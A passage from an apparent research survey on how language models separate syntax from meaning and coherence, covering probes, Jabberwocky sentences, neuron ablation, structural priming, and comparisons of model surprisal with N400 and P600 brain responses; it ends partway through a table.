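In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between sentences with the same structure was above 0.7 at every layer. The similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, rose to its highest values in the middle and clearly fell only at the last layer. This makes sense because paraphrases start out as different words in a different order, and the model has to combine those words before the common meaning can appear. Qwen2-7B and Gemma3-12B gave broadly similar results, but in Gemma the similarity between paraphrases peaked much earlier and then dipped, so meaning is not always strongest in the middle layers.

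How well each property shows up also depends on how the experimenter combines the tokens' hidden states. Joining those of the last few tokens end to end, which preserves their order, worked better for syntax, while averaging across tokens, which discards order, worked better for meaning.

Removing a sentence's own average strongly reduced the corresponding similarity, usually more than removing an unrelated sentence's average did. Shared English vocabulary can't explain the effect for meaning, because those averages came entirely from other languages.

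Acevedo and colleagues then tested whether removing meaning affected syntactic similarity, and whether removing syntax affected the similarity between paraphrases. Removing meaning left syntactic similarity largely intact, lowering it no more than removing the meaning of some other sentence did. Removing syntax clearly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, though by much less than removing meaning did. They suggest that a sentence's structure remains when its content is removed, but that part of the content depends on structure, such as which noun comes before the verb.

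A second pair of tests supports only half of this asymmetry. One was a classifier that identified a sentence's part-of-speech sequence. The other checked whether a sentence's true paraphrase was among the three closest candidates. The results for DeepSeek-V3 were:

| Removed from the hidden state | Sequence identified | Paraphrase in top three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| The sentence's own meaning | 85% | 66% |
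| The sentence's own syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Another sentence's meaning | 85% | 83% |
| Another sentence's syntax | 81% | 85% |

Removing syntax made the paraphrases slightly easier to find. Accuracy also rose in Qwen2-7B (91 to 92 percent) and Gemma3-12B (55 to 64 percent). This is probably because the paraphrases are designed to differ in structure, so removing syntax removes a difference between the sentences in each pair. The neighbourhood measure also depends on how a sentence relates to all the others, which may rely more on structure. However, each figure comes from a single run and from the best-performing layer, so there could be losses in the middle layers that the table doesn't show.

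The claim that syntax survives the removal of meaning is therefore the safer of the two. But the team tested it on joined tokens, where the meaning average accounts for less of the hidden state, so removing it takes less away.

Even in the middle layers, the two averages together account for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of a hidden state. The rest may include aspects of syntax and meaning that an average can't capture, as well as other kinds of information.

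Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, separated syntax from meaning without relying on averages. They trained a linear transformation that divides a hidden state into a part for syntax, a part for meaning and a remainder, then used each part to search for matching sentences. In one of the small models they tested, searches with the meaning part found about 6 percent as many structural matches as searches with the syntax part, while searches with the syntax part found about 34 percent as many matches in meaning as searches with the meaning part. Sorting individual neurons into two groups separated syntax from meaning far less well. The transformation separated them at all depths, which suggests that the distinction depends more on direction within the hidden state than on layer. But paraphrases often share words, so the meaning part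 may partly track vocabulary, and the team did not test how removing either part affects what a language model writes.

### What a sentence means and whether it makes sense

"Meaning" stands for several different properties in these experiments:

| Study | Typical comparison | Property |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acevedo and colleagues | a sentence and its paraphrase | what the sentence says |
| He and colleagues | a whisk or a cup adding air to a mixture | plausibility |
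| Li and colleagues | cats that won't eat or won't bake their food | semantic anomaly |
| Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou | a baker who bakes bread or sunlight | semantic anomaly |

Only the last two studies contrast sense with nonsense, and they use the oldest or smallest models. The evidence from DeepSeek-V3 is much stronger, but it shows that the model represents a sentence's content, which is different from representing whether the sentence makes sense.

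Changing one word of the example gives "We must carefully drink the rules", which has the same part-of-speech sequence as the original. A translator could easily put it into Spanish or Turkish. It would have a syntax average and a meaning average like any other sentence, and a model could probably match it to "The rules must be drunk with care". The procedure would capture the sentence's content without identifying it as nonsense.

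To represent content, a model needs a different vector for each sentence, but to represent coherence it needs one direction $w$ for which $w^\top h$ is higher when the hidden state $h$ comes from a sensible sentence than when it comes from nonsense, regardless of topic.

The averaging experiment could not have found such a direction even if DeepSeek-V3 has one. Acevedo and colleagues asked for meaningful sentences and excluded patterns that kept producing odd ones. If the model adds the same "makes sense" component to every meaningful sentence, all of their hidden states shift equally, and the researchers note that a shift common to all the data doesn't change their similarity measure.

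The depth at which a sentence's content appears in a model is a poor guide to the depth at which its coherence appears. Lepori and colleagues found that nonsense is the first of their categories to separate as depth increases, before the distinctions that need more knowledge of the world. The two kinds of representation may still be connected, since a model might have to combine the words of a sentence before it can detect that they clash. If so, the layers where content peaks would be a sensible place to look for coherence.

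### What the layers allow an intervention to do

To change what a sentence says but keep its structure, an experimenter has to choose a direction as well as a layer. The middle layers of DeepSeek-V3 are the obvious ones to try, but syntax is strong there too, so a large change in an arbitrary direction would probably damage both meaning and structure. The averages give some reason for optimism. Once the overall mean is subtracted, a sentence's syntax and meaning averages have a cosine of only about 0.1, so projecting out one leaves more than 99 percent of the other's length. Acevedo and colleagues expect that these averages could steer a model towards particular meanings or structures, but they did not test this while a model was writing.

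Changing structure while keeping meaning is harder. The early layers contain syntax and relatively little meaning, but a change made there carries into the later layers, which would then compute meaning from the altered structure.

The best layer for a probe may also be the wrong one for an intervention. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving although Mary is the nearer noun. Qwen3-14B chose the correct paraphrase for 58 percent of these sentences, while the best probe identified the right person every time. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 24 sentences and the probe's score is the best from many layers and inputs. In preliminary patching experiments on instruction-tuned models, the layer that the output draws on was about ten layers after the one the probe reads. Steering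 at the probe's best layer might therefore be too early, as it was when Bertolazzi and colleagues steered at an early layer of Qwen2.5 with almost no effect on its judgments.

There is also little sign that grammatical errors and nonsense affect a model's output at different depths. Hardy and Padó looked for error features at four depths in GPT-2, and layer 10 of 12 gave the best results for both subject-verb agreement and BLiMP's tests of animacy restrictions. Even at that layer, deleting the features that responded most to animacy violations also made the correct sentences more probable, so the features did not isolate the violations.

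## What models do with sentences stripped of meaningful words

Syntax and meaning overlap across a model's layers, so some researchers have instead tried to separate them in the text by removing the meaning and keeping the structure. One method replaces the content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) with made-up words, producing a Jabberwocky sentence. The other replaces them with real words of the same grammatical type that don't make sense together, as Gulordava's team did in their agreement tests.

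| Version | Sentence |
| --- | --- |
| Original | The chef baked the tastiest pizza. |
| Made-up words | The plon traffed the brishest gwelk. |
| Real words that don't fit | The desk considered the sincerest airplane. |

Chervenak gives the original and the real-word version as examples in *The Banana-Exporting Casino Imprisoned the Neutron*, a student paper. All three sentences have the same structure and keep "the", "-ed" and "-est". But a desk can't consider anything, so the last sentence breaks a selectional restriction. "Traffed" has no known restrictions, so the plon may have done something ordinary.

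*Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the name "Jabberwocky" for text in which real words swap places with others of the same grammatical type. Elsewhere, the name can refer to text with made-up words.

### Probes that recover sentence structure

In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced a probe that looks for a sentence's grammatical tree in a model's hidden states. The tree links each word to the word it depends on. In the example, "chef" and "pizza" both link to "baked", and "tastiest" links to "pizza", so "chef" and "tastiest" are three links apart. The probe learns a matrix $B$ that makes

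$$d(i,j) = \|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2$$

as close as possible to the number of links between words $i$ and $j$. It worked well on ordinary text, and many later papers cited it as evidence that BERT encodes syntax.

A probe could find many of the right syntactic links just from which words tend to occur together, such as "chef", "bake" and "pizza". Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this on BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary English and tested them on sentences where made-up words replaced many of the real ones. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done as well on these sentences as on ordinary ones.

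Every probe did worse on sentences stripped of meaningful words. One kind, trained to get the whole tree right, found on average 15.4 percentage points fewer of the correct links. The other, Hewitt and Manning's, was scored by how well its distances between words correlated with those in the true tree. On that measure, BERT's lead over a baseline shrank by 53 percent and RoBERTa's by 77 percent. The baseline ignores the words and guesses the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

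The probes had therefore relied partly on word meaning. This doesn't show that the models lack syntax, and Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't claim it does. A probe trained on ordinary sentences learns whatever works on them and may miss purely syntactic information that the hidden states also contain. Training the probe on Jabberwocky sentences too would be a fairer test, but the researchers had too few made-up words to do this. Even without that training, the whole-tree probe on BERT beat a baseline with no access to context by 20.4 points.

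The made-up words might also have hurt performance because BERT had never seen them. Chervenak avoided that problem by using real words. For each sentence, a program generated ten substitute sentences and kept the one whose words were least associated with each other. Hewitt and Manning's probe found 52.4 percent of the correct links in these sentences, compared with 76.4 percent in the originals, a drop that unfamiliar words can't explain.

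This drop is also about twice the one Hall Maudslay and Cotterell found for BERT (78.9 to 67.1 percent), which Chervenak takes as a sign of how much the probe depends on relationships between word meanings. The two drops are not directly comparable, though, because the smaller one comes from the whole-tree probe and a different corpus.

Li and Kim's grammar probes lost only about one point on implausible sentences. The difference is probably due to the task. The association between chefs and baking helps a probe link "chef" to "baked", but it doesn't help much in spotting a wrong verb ending.

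### Removing neurons found on English

*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller, 2025) addresses whether the same parts of a model handle grammar with and without meaningful words. It compares natural grammar, which is hierarchical because phrases nest inside other phrases, with invented "linear" rules that depend only on word position.

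| Grammar | Follows the rule | Breaks the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical, English | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Hierarchical, made-up words | a wug ungos the snorfle | a wug ungos snorfle the |
| Linear, English ("doesn't" comes fifth) | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |

They showed six models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, ten labelled examples of a rule and asked whether a new sentence followed it. There were three grammars of each kind. Averaging the published accuracies over models and grammars gives the following, where guessing would score 50 percent:

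| | Hierarchical | Linear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 84% | 63% |
| Made-up words | 66% | 57% |

The models kept some of their advantage on natural grammar but lost much of their accuracy. The loss varied a lot by construction. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 98 to 61 percent on sentences with a subordinate clause, but only from 96 to 89 percent on passives.

The team then estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct answer and selected the top 1 percent for each grammar. To remove a neuron, they fixed its activity at its average value. Removing the top neurons for hierarchical English significantly lowered accuracy on hierarchical Jabberwocky sentences, and lowered it more than removing the top neurons for linear English or a random set. The models must therefore use some of the same neurons for natural grammar whether or not the content words mean anything.

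The result was less clear for linear Jabberwocky sentences, where removing the linear neurons did not have a significantly different effect from removing the hierarchical ones.

Part of the transfer also has a simpler possible explanation. All the rule-breaking sentences in the hierarchical English grammars, and their made-up counterparts, end in "a" or "the". A model could catch that error without representing any nested structure, and the neurons might only detect a misplaced article. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the neurons only on this judgment task.

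### Priming with nonsensical sentences

Priming requires neither a probe nor a question to the model. People who have just read "A pilot bought an attorney a pie" are more likely to use the same construction in their next sentence, even with entirely different words. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured the equivalent in language models. For a target sentence $T_X$ with structure $X$, they compared its log-probability after a sentence with the same structure, $P_X$, and after one with the same content but the alternative structure, $P_Y$:

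$$\text{PE}_X = \log P(T_X \mid P_X) - \log P(T_X \mid P_Y)$$

They examined the second-largest version of GPT-2 in detail. They made the first sentence nonsensical by choosing nouns that break the verb's selectional restrictions, as in "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate".

| Structure of the target | Targets more probable after a matching sensible sentence | Average effect after nonsense |
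| --- | --- | --- |
| Active (the nurse purchased the beer) | 60.5% | negative |
| Passive (the beer was purchased by the nurse) | 81.0% | positive but smaller |
| Prepositional object (sent the tea to the band) | 65.4% | negative |
| Double object (sent the band the tea) | 72.1% | positive but smaller |

Nonsensical passives seem to have made any following sentence more probable to GPT-2, whatever its structure. The effect for actives was negative, meaning that an active sentence was more probable after a nonsensical passive than after a nonsensical active. The results therefore do not show that GPT-2 still recognises passives in nonsense but no longer recognises actives.

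Suppose a matching structure adds $m$ to the log-probability and a passive first sentence adds $b$ to any target. Then

$$\text{PE}_{\text{passive}} = m + b, \qquad \text{PE}_{\text{active}} = m - b$$

If $m$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the effects are 0.7 and −0.3, even though matching helps both structures equally. The average of the two effects is $m$, so it measures the remaining benefit of matching better than either effect alone. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 may still use some structural information from nonsensical sentences, but that its encoding of structure is not fully independent of plausibility. By contrast, earlier experiments found that nonsensical sentences prime people about as strongly as sensible ones.

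### Whether models agree about nonsense

If models shared an abstract representation of syntax, they should organise Jabberwocky sentences in similar ways. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models, from BERT to Llama and Mistral models with about 7 billion parameters. For each model, they measured the distance between the hidden states of every pair of texts, then correlated these distances between models. A high correlation means that two models represent the same pairs of texts as similar.

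They started from 750 sentences and removed word meaning, sentence structure or both. The lists contain only content words, in random order. Applied to the sentence about the chef, the four conditions would look like this:

| Condition | Example | Agreement between models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | The chef baked the tastiest pizza | highest |
| Word list | pizza baked chef tastiest | 0.38 |
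| Jabberwocky sentence | The plon traffed the brishest gwelk | 0.34 |
| Nonword list | gwelk traffed plon brishest | 0.31 |

Sentences with just one content word replaced by a made-up word scored about 0.48 on agreement, and intact sentences scored higher. Compared with nonword lists, structure alone adds 0.03 and word meaning alone adds 0.07. If these contributions were independent, intact sentences should score about 0.41, but they score well above that. Models seem to agree most when structure and meaning are both present and can interact.

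The agreement on nonword lists can't come from grammar or word meaning. Some of it may come from spelling, length or repetition. Wu and Khosla always replaced a given word with the same nonword, so two lists could share one. Agreement is 0.03 higher for Jabberwocky sentences, but this is weak evidence of shared syntax because the sentences contain words like "the" and the lists don't. Low agreement between models doesn't show that any one of them fails to represent the structure, since two models could represent it in different ways.

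### Recovering a meaning from made-up words

These experiments assume that made-up words leave a sentence with structure but little meaning, which is less true of longer passages. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a passage that included "sprarb phlaint has phlol over any bredge strith's phlaint". The model worked out that the passage was about federal law overriding state law. A research assistant who read the same text could only say that it had "Hammurabi code" vibes.

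The sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own. Within a longer passage of equally strange text, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair". The endings and repetition of the made-up words in the passage, and the ordinary words between them, narrowed down the possibilities.

Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and speech. They converted each translation and its original into vectors, whose similarity averaged 0.59. The similarity was 0.43 when a translation was paired with a random original from the same genre, so the model recovered more than the genre. Passages with a higher share of function words, such as "the", "he" and "into",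 were easier to translate.

Memorization explains some of the best results, including a near-perfect 0.99 for *Great Expectations*. But unpublished student essays averaged 0.61, compared with 0.69 for matched texts that the model had probably seen in training. Nine pairs are too few to rule out a real advantage for familiar texts.

The translations are often plausible but incorrect. The legal passage was originally about labels on medical devices, but Gemini made it about cigarettes. OpenAI's o3 turned a question about eating Dutch breakfast bacon raw into one about the safety of MSG. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3's answer changed to smoked beef. The structure seems to limit the meaning to a type of situation, and the model fills in typical details.

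Context appears to matter much more to models than the made-up words themselves. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found that models show little of people's sensitivity to the spelling and sound patterns of isolated made-up words. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes asking models to write stories in a version of English with invented content words, and argues that meaning guides what they produce.

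Treating Jabberwocky text as meaningless or incoherent would be a mistake, because many sensible sentences would fit the same grammatical frame. A coherence detector should arguably give "The plon traffed the brishest gwelk" a neutral score and "The desk considered the sincerest airplane" a low one. If it scored both equally low, it might only be detecting unfamiliar text.

This is a smaller problem for the studies of syntax, which mostly used short, isolated sentences and older or smaller models. Lupyan and Yang report that base models can't do the translation task at all, ordinary instruction-tuned models do it badly, and only reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, succeed. Still, a base model might infer something about a made-up word without being able to translate it.

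### Writing nonsense on purpose

*Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) reports preliminary tests in which base models could write implausible sentences, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write ungrammatical or truly meaningless ones. Models seem to gain the ability to write both after fine-tuning on even a small set of instructions and answers that contains no judgments of grammar. In another informal test, people rated GPT-5's attempts at meaningless sentences, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", about as meaningless as those written by adults.

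A base model may fail because it was trained only to continue text, not to follow requests. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is also unlikely to have created the distinction between grammar and meaning. It seems more likely to help a model use a distinction it already represents, since Lepori and colleagues could separate nonsense from other events using the hidden states of base models.

### How far syntax is independent of word meaning

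The neuron study gives the best evidence that models process syntax independently of word meaning, because removing neurons selected using ordinary English also impaired judgments about sentences with made-up words. But accuracy on those sentences was already much lower than on ordinary ones, and the other experiments also found that structure is harder to recover or has less effect without sensible content. Models can clearly do some syntactic processing without word meaning, but they normally use syntax and meaning together.

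Some grammatical knowledge may also be tied to particular words. English speakers say "the sleeping child" but avoid "the asleep child", and they extend this restriction to made-up adjectives of the same kind. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models follow the restriction for familiar adjectives but not for new ones, even though they can infer a new word's meaning from context. The models may not have recognised which made-up adjectives belonged to the restricted class. If they did, the failure would be grammatical rather than semantic, and removing familiar words from a sentence would take away some of the grammatical knowledge a model can use, as well as the meaning.

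## How model responses compare with human brain and reading data

Psychologists tested whether people respond differently to nonsense and bad grammar long before anyone studied this in language models. They place electrodes on the scalp, show a sentence one word at a time, and average the voltage that follows a critical word over many sentences and readers. This average is called an event-related potential, and it is the brain's typical response to that kind of word.

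The N400 is a negative dip in the brain's electrical response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences like "He takes his coffee with cream and dog", where "dog" produces a larger N400 than "sugar" does. The P600 is a positive swing that often peaks around 600 milliseconds, and grammatical errors such as "an amusing anecdotes" produce it. The simple interpretation was that the N400 reflects meaning and the P600 reflects grammar. If that were right, the brain would separate the two neatly.

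### Role reversals and the rival accounts

The simple reading ran into trouble with sentences like "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam". The grammar is fine, but eggs can't eat, so Kuperberg and colleagues expected a larger N400. As *Category Mistakes Electrified* recounts, they found a P600 instead. Other experiments gave similar results (the javelin sentences keep the Dutch word order):

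| Sentence | Response compared with a sensible version |
| --- | --- |
| The hearty meal was devouring | P600 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | N400 |
| The javelin has the athletes thrown | P600 |
| The javelin has the athletes summarised | N400 and P600 |

Neither meals nor tabletops can devour anything, but people do devour meals. The N400 therefore seems to depend on whether the words are related in meaning, and when they are, it may not increase even if the sentence breaks a selectional restriction.

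*Single-trial neurodynamics reveal N400 and P600 coupling in language comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Crocker and Brouwer, 2023) compares two explanations of the N400 and P600. In multi-stream models, one process quickly forms a plausible meaning from the content words, such as "athletes threw a javelin", while another follows the grammar. An N400 appears when the first process finds no plausible meaning, and a P600 appears when the results of the two processes conflict. In Retrieval-Integration theory, the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, and the P600 reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the interpretation so far. "Thrown" is easy to retrieve after "javelin" and "athletes" but hard to integrate.

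According to Aurnhammer and colleagues, multi-stream models imply that an odd word should enlarge either the N400 or the P600 brain response, while Retrieval-Integration theory implies that both should usually grow together. In 2,027 trials from 40 readers, larger N400s were associated with larger P600s, which favours Retrieval-Integration. This result depends on a statistical correction for slow voltage drifts, which make the raw data appear to show the opposite pattern.

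### How well surprisal predicts the N400

A third view is that the N400 mainly reflects prediction, and language models can be used to test this. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Prediction*, recorded brain responses from 50 people and compared them with surprisal from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. They used 125 sentence openings with four endings each. The figures below are averages for each type of ending.

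| "It's hard to admit when one is..." | Type of ending | People who supplied it | Implausibility (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wrong | most expected | 49.8% | 1.4 |
| incorrect | related to the expected word | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| lonely | unrelated | 2.3% | 1.5 |
| screened | implausible | 0% | 4.3 |

The N400 was smallest for the expected endings and largest for the implausible ones. The related endings produced almost as small a response as the expected ones, although few people had supplied them.

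The team then tested how much each of several measures improved a regression predicting the N400 on individual trials. GPT-3's surprisal improved it most, with a chi-square of 126.6, followed by human plausibility ratings (114.5), the better of two measures of word-vector similarity (49.1), and the share of people who supplied the word (31.6). The chi-squares can be used to rank the measures, but they are not percentages of the N400 explained. Once surprisal was in the regression, adding the plausibility ratings made no significant difference.

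So GPT-3's surprisal alone accounted for the effects of predictability and plausibility, and for most of the effect of relatedness. But GPT-3 predicted too large a difference between endings like "wrong" and "incorrect". N400 amplitude also isn't quite proportional to surprisal. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* reports that, in 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, surprisal raised to the power 0.6 captured all the variation that surprisal and raw probability explained. On that curve, doubling a word's surprisal increases the predicted effect by about half.

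These results make the N400 less useful as a standard for coherence. If the N400 mostly tracks how expected a word is, a model that predicts it well may have the same limitation as string probability, which doesn't separate nonsense from other reasons a word is unlikely.

### Two responses and one number

Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, chose three German experiments in which a word's association with its context and its plausibility vary separately:

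| Critical word | What varies | Larger N400 | Larger P600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| axe | A lumberjack sharpens or eats it, after stacking wood or watching a film | after "ate" and after the film | after "ate" |
| menu | John opens it after entering a restaurant, leaving a restaurant or entering an apartment | in the apartment | after leaving the restaurant and in the apartment |
| tourist | Someone dismisses, weighs or signs the tourist, whom the story has mentioned repeatedly | no difference | rises from "dismissed" to "weighed" to "signed" |

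The P600 for the apartment becomes visible only after a correction, because the large N400 before it overlaps with it.

The menu sentences show why a single probability can't explain both responses. The N400 is the same whether John has entered or left the restaurant, but the P600 is larger when he has left. A model's surprisal would therefore have to be equal in both cases to match the N400, but higher when he has left to match the P600.

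Krieger and colleagues tested three models ranging from 176 million to 13 billion parameters. In the largest, "menu" had higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant than when he had not. This fits the meaning of the story, but it predicts an N400 difference that readers don't show. In the smallest, surprisal was almost the same in both cases, which matched the N400, probably because it reflected the association between restaurants and menus but not whether the story made sense.

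None of the models reproduced the P600 pattern for the menu. For the tourist, surprisal rose from "dismissed" to "weighed" but not from "weighed" to "signed". The two larger models did better on the axe, where the anomaly is more obvious. Surprisal was still a statistically significant predictor in almost every overall test, so significance alone is weak evidence that a model has the right pattern. Krieger and colleagues also cite two studies in which surprisal did predict the P600, one using ordinary sentences and one using jokes.

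Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, found no significant relationship between GPT-2's surprisal and the P600 in any of three experiments. They propose that surprisal is the sum of two kinds of effort. A reader first forms a rough impression of the word $x$ in context $c$, which may be a more expected word $w$ that resembles it:

$$q(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\big(-\lambda\, d(w, x)\big)\, p_0(w)$$

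Here $q(w)$ is the probability that the impression is $w$, and $p_0(w)$ is the probability the reader gave $w$ beforehand in that context. The distance $d$ measures how much the two words differ in form and meaning, $\lambda$ sets how closely the reader attends to the actual word, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The shallow surprisal $A$ is the distance from the expectation to the rough impression, and the deep surprisal $B$ is whatever remains:

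$$A = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0), \qquad B = -\log p(x \mid c) - A$$

If the impression settles on a single word, $A$ is simply that word's surprisal. Li and Futrell predict that $A$ drives the N400 and $B$ the P600. The responses in this table are real, but the numbers are invented:

| "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing..." | Surprisal | $A$ | $B$ | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
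| anecdote | 1 | 1 | 0 | baseline |
| hearse | 10 | 10 | 0 | N400 |
| anecdotes | 10 | 1 | 9 | P600 |
| antidote | 10 | 5 | 5 | smaller N400 and a P600 |

The last three endings are equally surprising, but readers respond to each differently. "Anecdotes" is so close to the expected word that readers notice no problem at first, while "hearse" doesn't resemble any likely word.

Shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three experiments, and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. But Li and Futrell chose $\lambda$ for each experiment by looking at the simulated responses, which made a good fit easier to get. They generated the candidate words by prompting GPT-3, and one example in the prompt, "The hearty meal was devouring", came from an experiment they simulated. They also report that, for a given surprisal, larger N400s went with smaller P600s, as their theory predicts, but the voltage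 drifts that Aurnhammer and colleagues describe could produce the same pattern.

A model's output probability combines the two quantities, but its hidden states might still keep them separate. Krieger and colleagues suggest looking for counterparts of the N400 in early layers and of the P600 in later ones. Layer-by-layer surprisal scores from BERT and related models could be a starting point for this search.

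### Illusions of coherence in Dutch

Most of these experiments concern one odd word in one sentence. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses short Dutch stories in which each sentence makes sense but the sentences may not fit together. In one, Megan finds a bowl of fruit at her hotel and eats a piece. The next morning she "again" eats an apple, which makes sense only if she has eaten one before. The story also mentions a piece of fruit she did not eat, as a distractor.

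The materials came from two earlier studies of human readers, and Takmaz and colleagues used three of the experiments:

- One had 36 sets of four stories about a single person, like Megan.
- Another had 36 sets of eight stories about two people. A manager eats a pear, an assistant eats an apple, and the manager then "again" eats an apple. Half of the stories mention the two events in the opposite order.
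- The third used "too", as in a story about an acquaintance who is "also a businessman".

People read the critical words of an incoherent story faster when the distractor matched them. For example, mentioning an apple that Megan did not eat made it easier to read that she "again" ate one. In one experiment, people also rated such stories as more acceptable, though the effect is clearer in eye movements than in ratings. Psychologists call this effect a coherence illusion and attribute it to imperfect memory retrieval, in which "again" prompts a search for an earlier event and a similar but wrong one comes to mind.

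The team tested six Dutch models, from small versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo to the 7-billion-parameter GEITje, and four multilingual ones with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. In the stories about Megan and similar characters, all ten gave the same order of surprisal. These are the averages for the object ("an apple") in two of them, in bits, where each extra bit halves the probability:

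| What Megan did earlier | Coherent? | GEITje | GPT-Neo (125M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ate a yellow apple but no green apple | yes | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Ate a yellow apple but no green pear | yes | 4.7 | 7.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear but no green apple | no | 8.5 | 8.1 |
| Ate a yellow pear but no green pear | no | 17.4 | 13.3 |

The illusion appears in the last two rows. Both stories are incoherent, but mentioning an uneaten apple cuts GEITje's surprisal by about 9 bits and GPT-Neo's by about 5. Language models generally assign a higher probability to a word that has already occurred, relevant or not, so this drop could occur without any sensitivity to coherence.

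The two middle rows test coherence better because they contain the same words, arranged differently. To tell them apart, a model has to track which fruit Megan ate. Incoherence adds 3.9 bits in GEITje but only 0.9 in GPT-Neo. In the stories about two people, it adds 3.6 bits in GEITje and 0.1 in GPT-Neo. GEITje evidently keeps some track of who ate what, while GPT-Neo responds mostly to repetition. In the experiment with "too", the Dutch models hardly distinguished the equivalent pair, but the mismatch there is between a businesswoman and a businessman, which many readers might not find incoherent either.

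Surprisal from both models also predicted how long people looked at the critical words. An increase of one standard deviation in GEITje's surprisal was associated with about 7 percent more total looking time in the stories about one person and 12 percent more in those about two. But once the regression included whether the target and distractor matched, GEITje's surprisal remained significant in only one of six comparisons, compared with four of six for GPT-Neo. Much of the agreement between GEITje's surprisal and looking times therefore comes from differences between the four kinds of story, and its surprisal adds little information about individual stories.

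The second metric, attention entropy, measures how widely a model spreads its attention over earlier words. Each attention module contains several heads, and each head gives the earlier words weights $a_j$ that add up to one. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_j a_j \log_2 a_j$$

which is 0 if a head attends to one word and 2 bits if it attends equally to four. The team compared the two incoherent kinds of story at the word "again" or "too". In the medium-sized Dutch GPT-2, the heads whose entropy differed were mostly in the later half of the layers. In EuroLLM, one of the multilingual models, the strongest differences were in the middle layers.

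The limitation is that neither story is incoherent yet at the word "again". The sentence could still go on to say that Megan eats a pear. The entropy at that word can only reflect that one story has mentioned two kinds of fruit and the other has mentioned one.

The team then disabled the 25 heads with the largest differences. Surprisal stayed the same for the stories that never mentioned an apple and changed for the other three kinds. Takmaz and colleagues infer that the heads help track coherence, both real and illusory. A simpler explanation is that the heads promote words that have already occurred, since only the unaffected stories had no earlier mention of an apple. The paper doesn't report disabling random heads for comparison.

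The third metric, energy, comes from research on associative memory. A head compares a query vector $\xi$ for the current token with a key vector $x_i$ for each earlier one, and a close match should give a low energy:

$$E = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\beta x_i^\top \xi} + \frac{1}{2}\xi^\top\xi + \frac{1}{\beta}\log N + \frac{1}{2}M^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of keys, $M$ is the length of the longest key, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Energy differed between the kinds of story, but it did not follow their order of coherence. In the Dutch GPT-2 models, the fully matching, coherent stories had the highest energy both at the word "apple" and just before it. The incoherent stories that had not mentioned an apple earlier generally had the lowest energy at "apple".

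Takmaz and colleagues suggest that the energy rose because "apple" matched several earlier words at once. In their formula, however, an extra match increases the sum and so lowers the energy if nothing else changes. Energy may be worth studying further, but these results don't support using it as a measure of coherence.

A linear probe on the hidden states of GPT-2 medium identified which of the four kinds of story the model was processing with 71.9 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent by chance. The team reported the best test result from 40 rounds of training, and the test set had only about 30 stories. The probe could also do well by detecting which fruit words had occurred. Training it only on the two middle rows of the table would show whether it detects coherence.

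### What a match with people supports

A match between surprisal and human data is evidence that a model's probabilities depend on some of the same properties of text that affect readers. It is much weaker evidence about how the model or the reader produces the response. A person may find "apple" easier to process because they misremember which fruit Megan ate, while a model may give it a higher probability simply because the word has already appeared.

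More varied tests can expose such differences. Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024), in *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, compared GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa with the N400 on three kinds of change:

| Change | Example | N400 | Models' surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swap two nouns | "which customer the waitress served" / "which waitress the customer served" | little or no effect | small effect, none in the smallest GPT-2 |
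| Change the verb's ending | "the meal was devoured" / "the meal was devouring" | little or no effect | largest effect |
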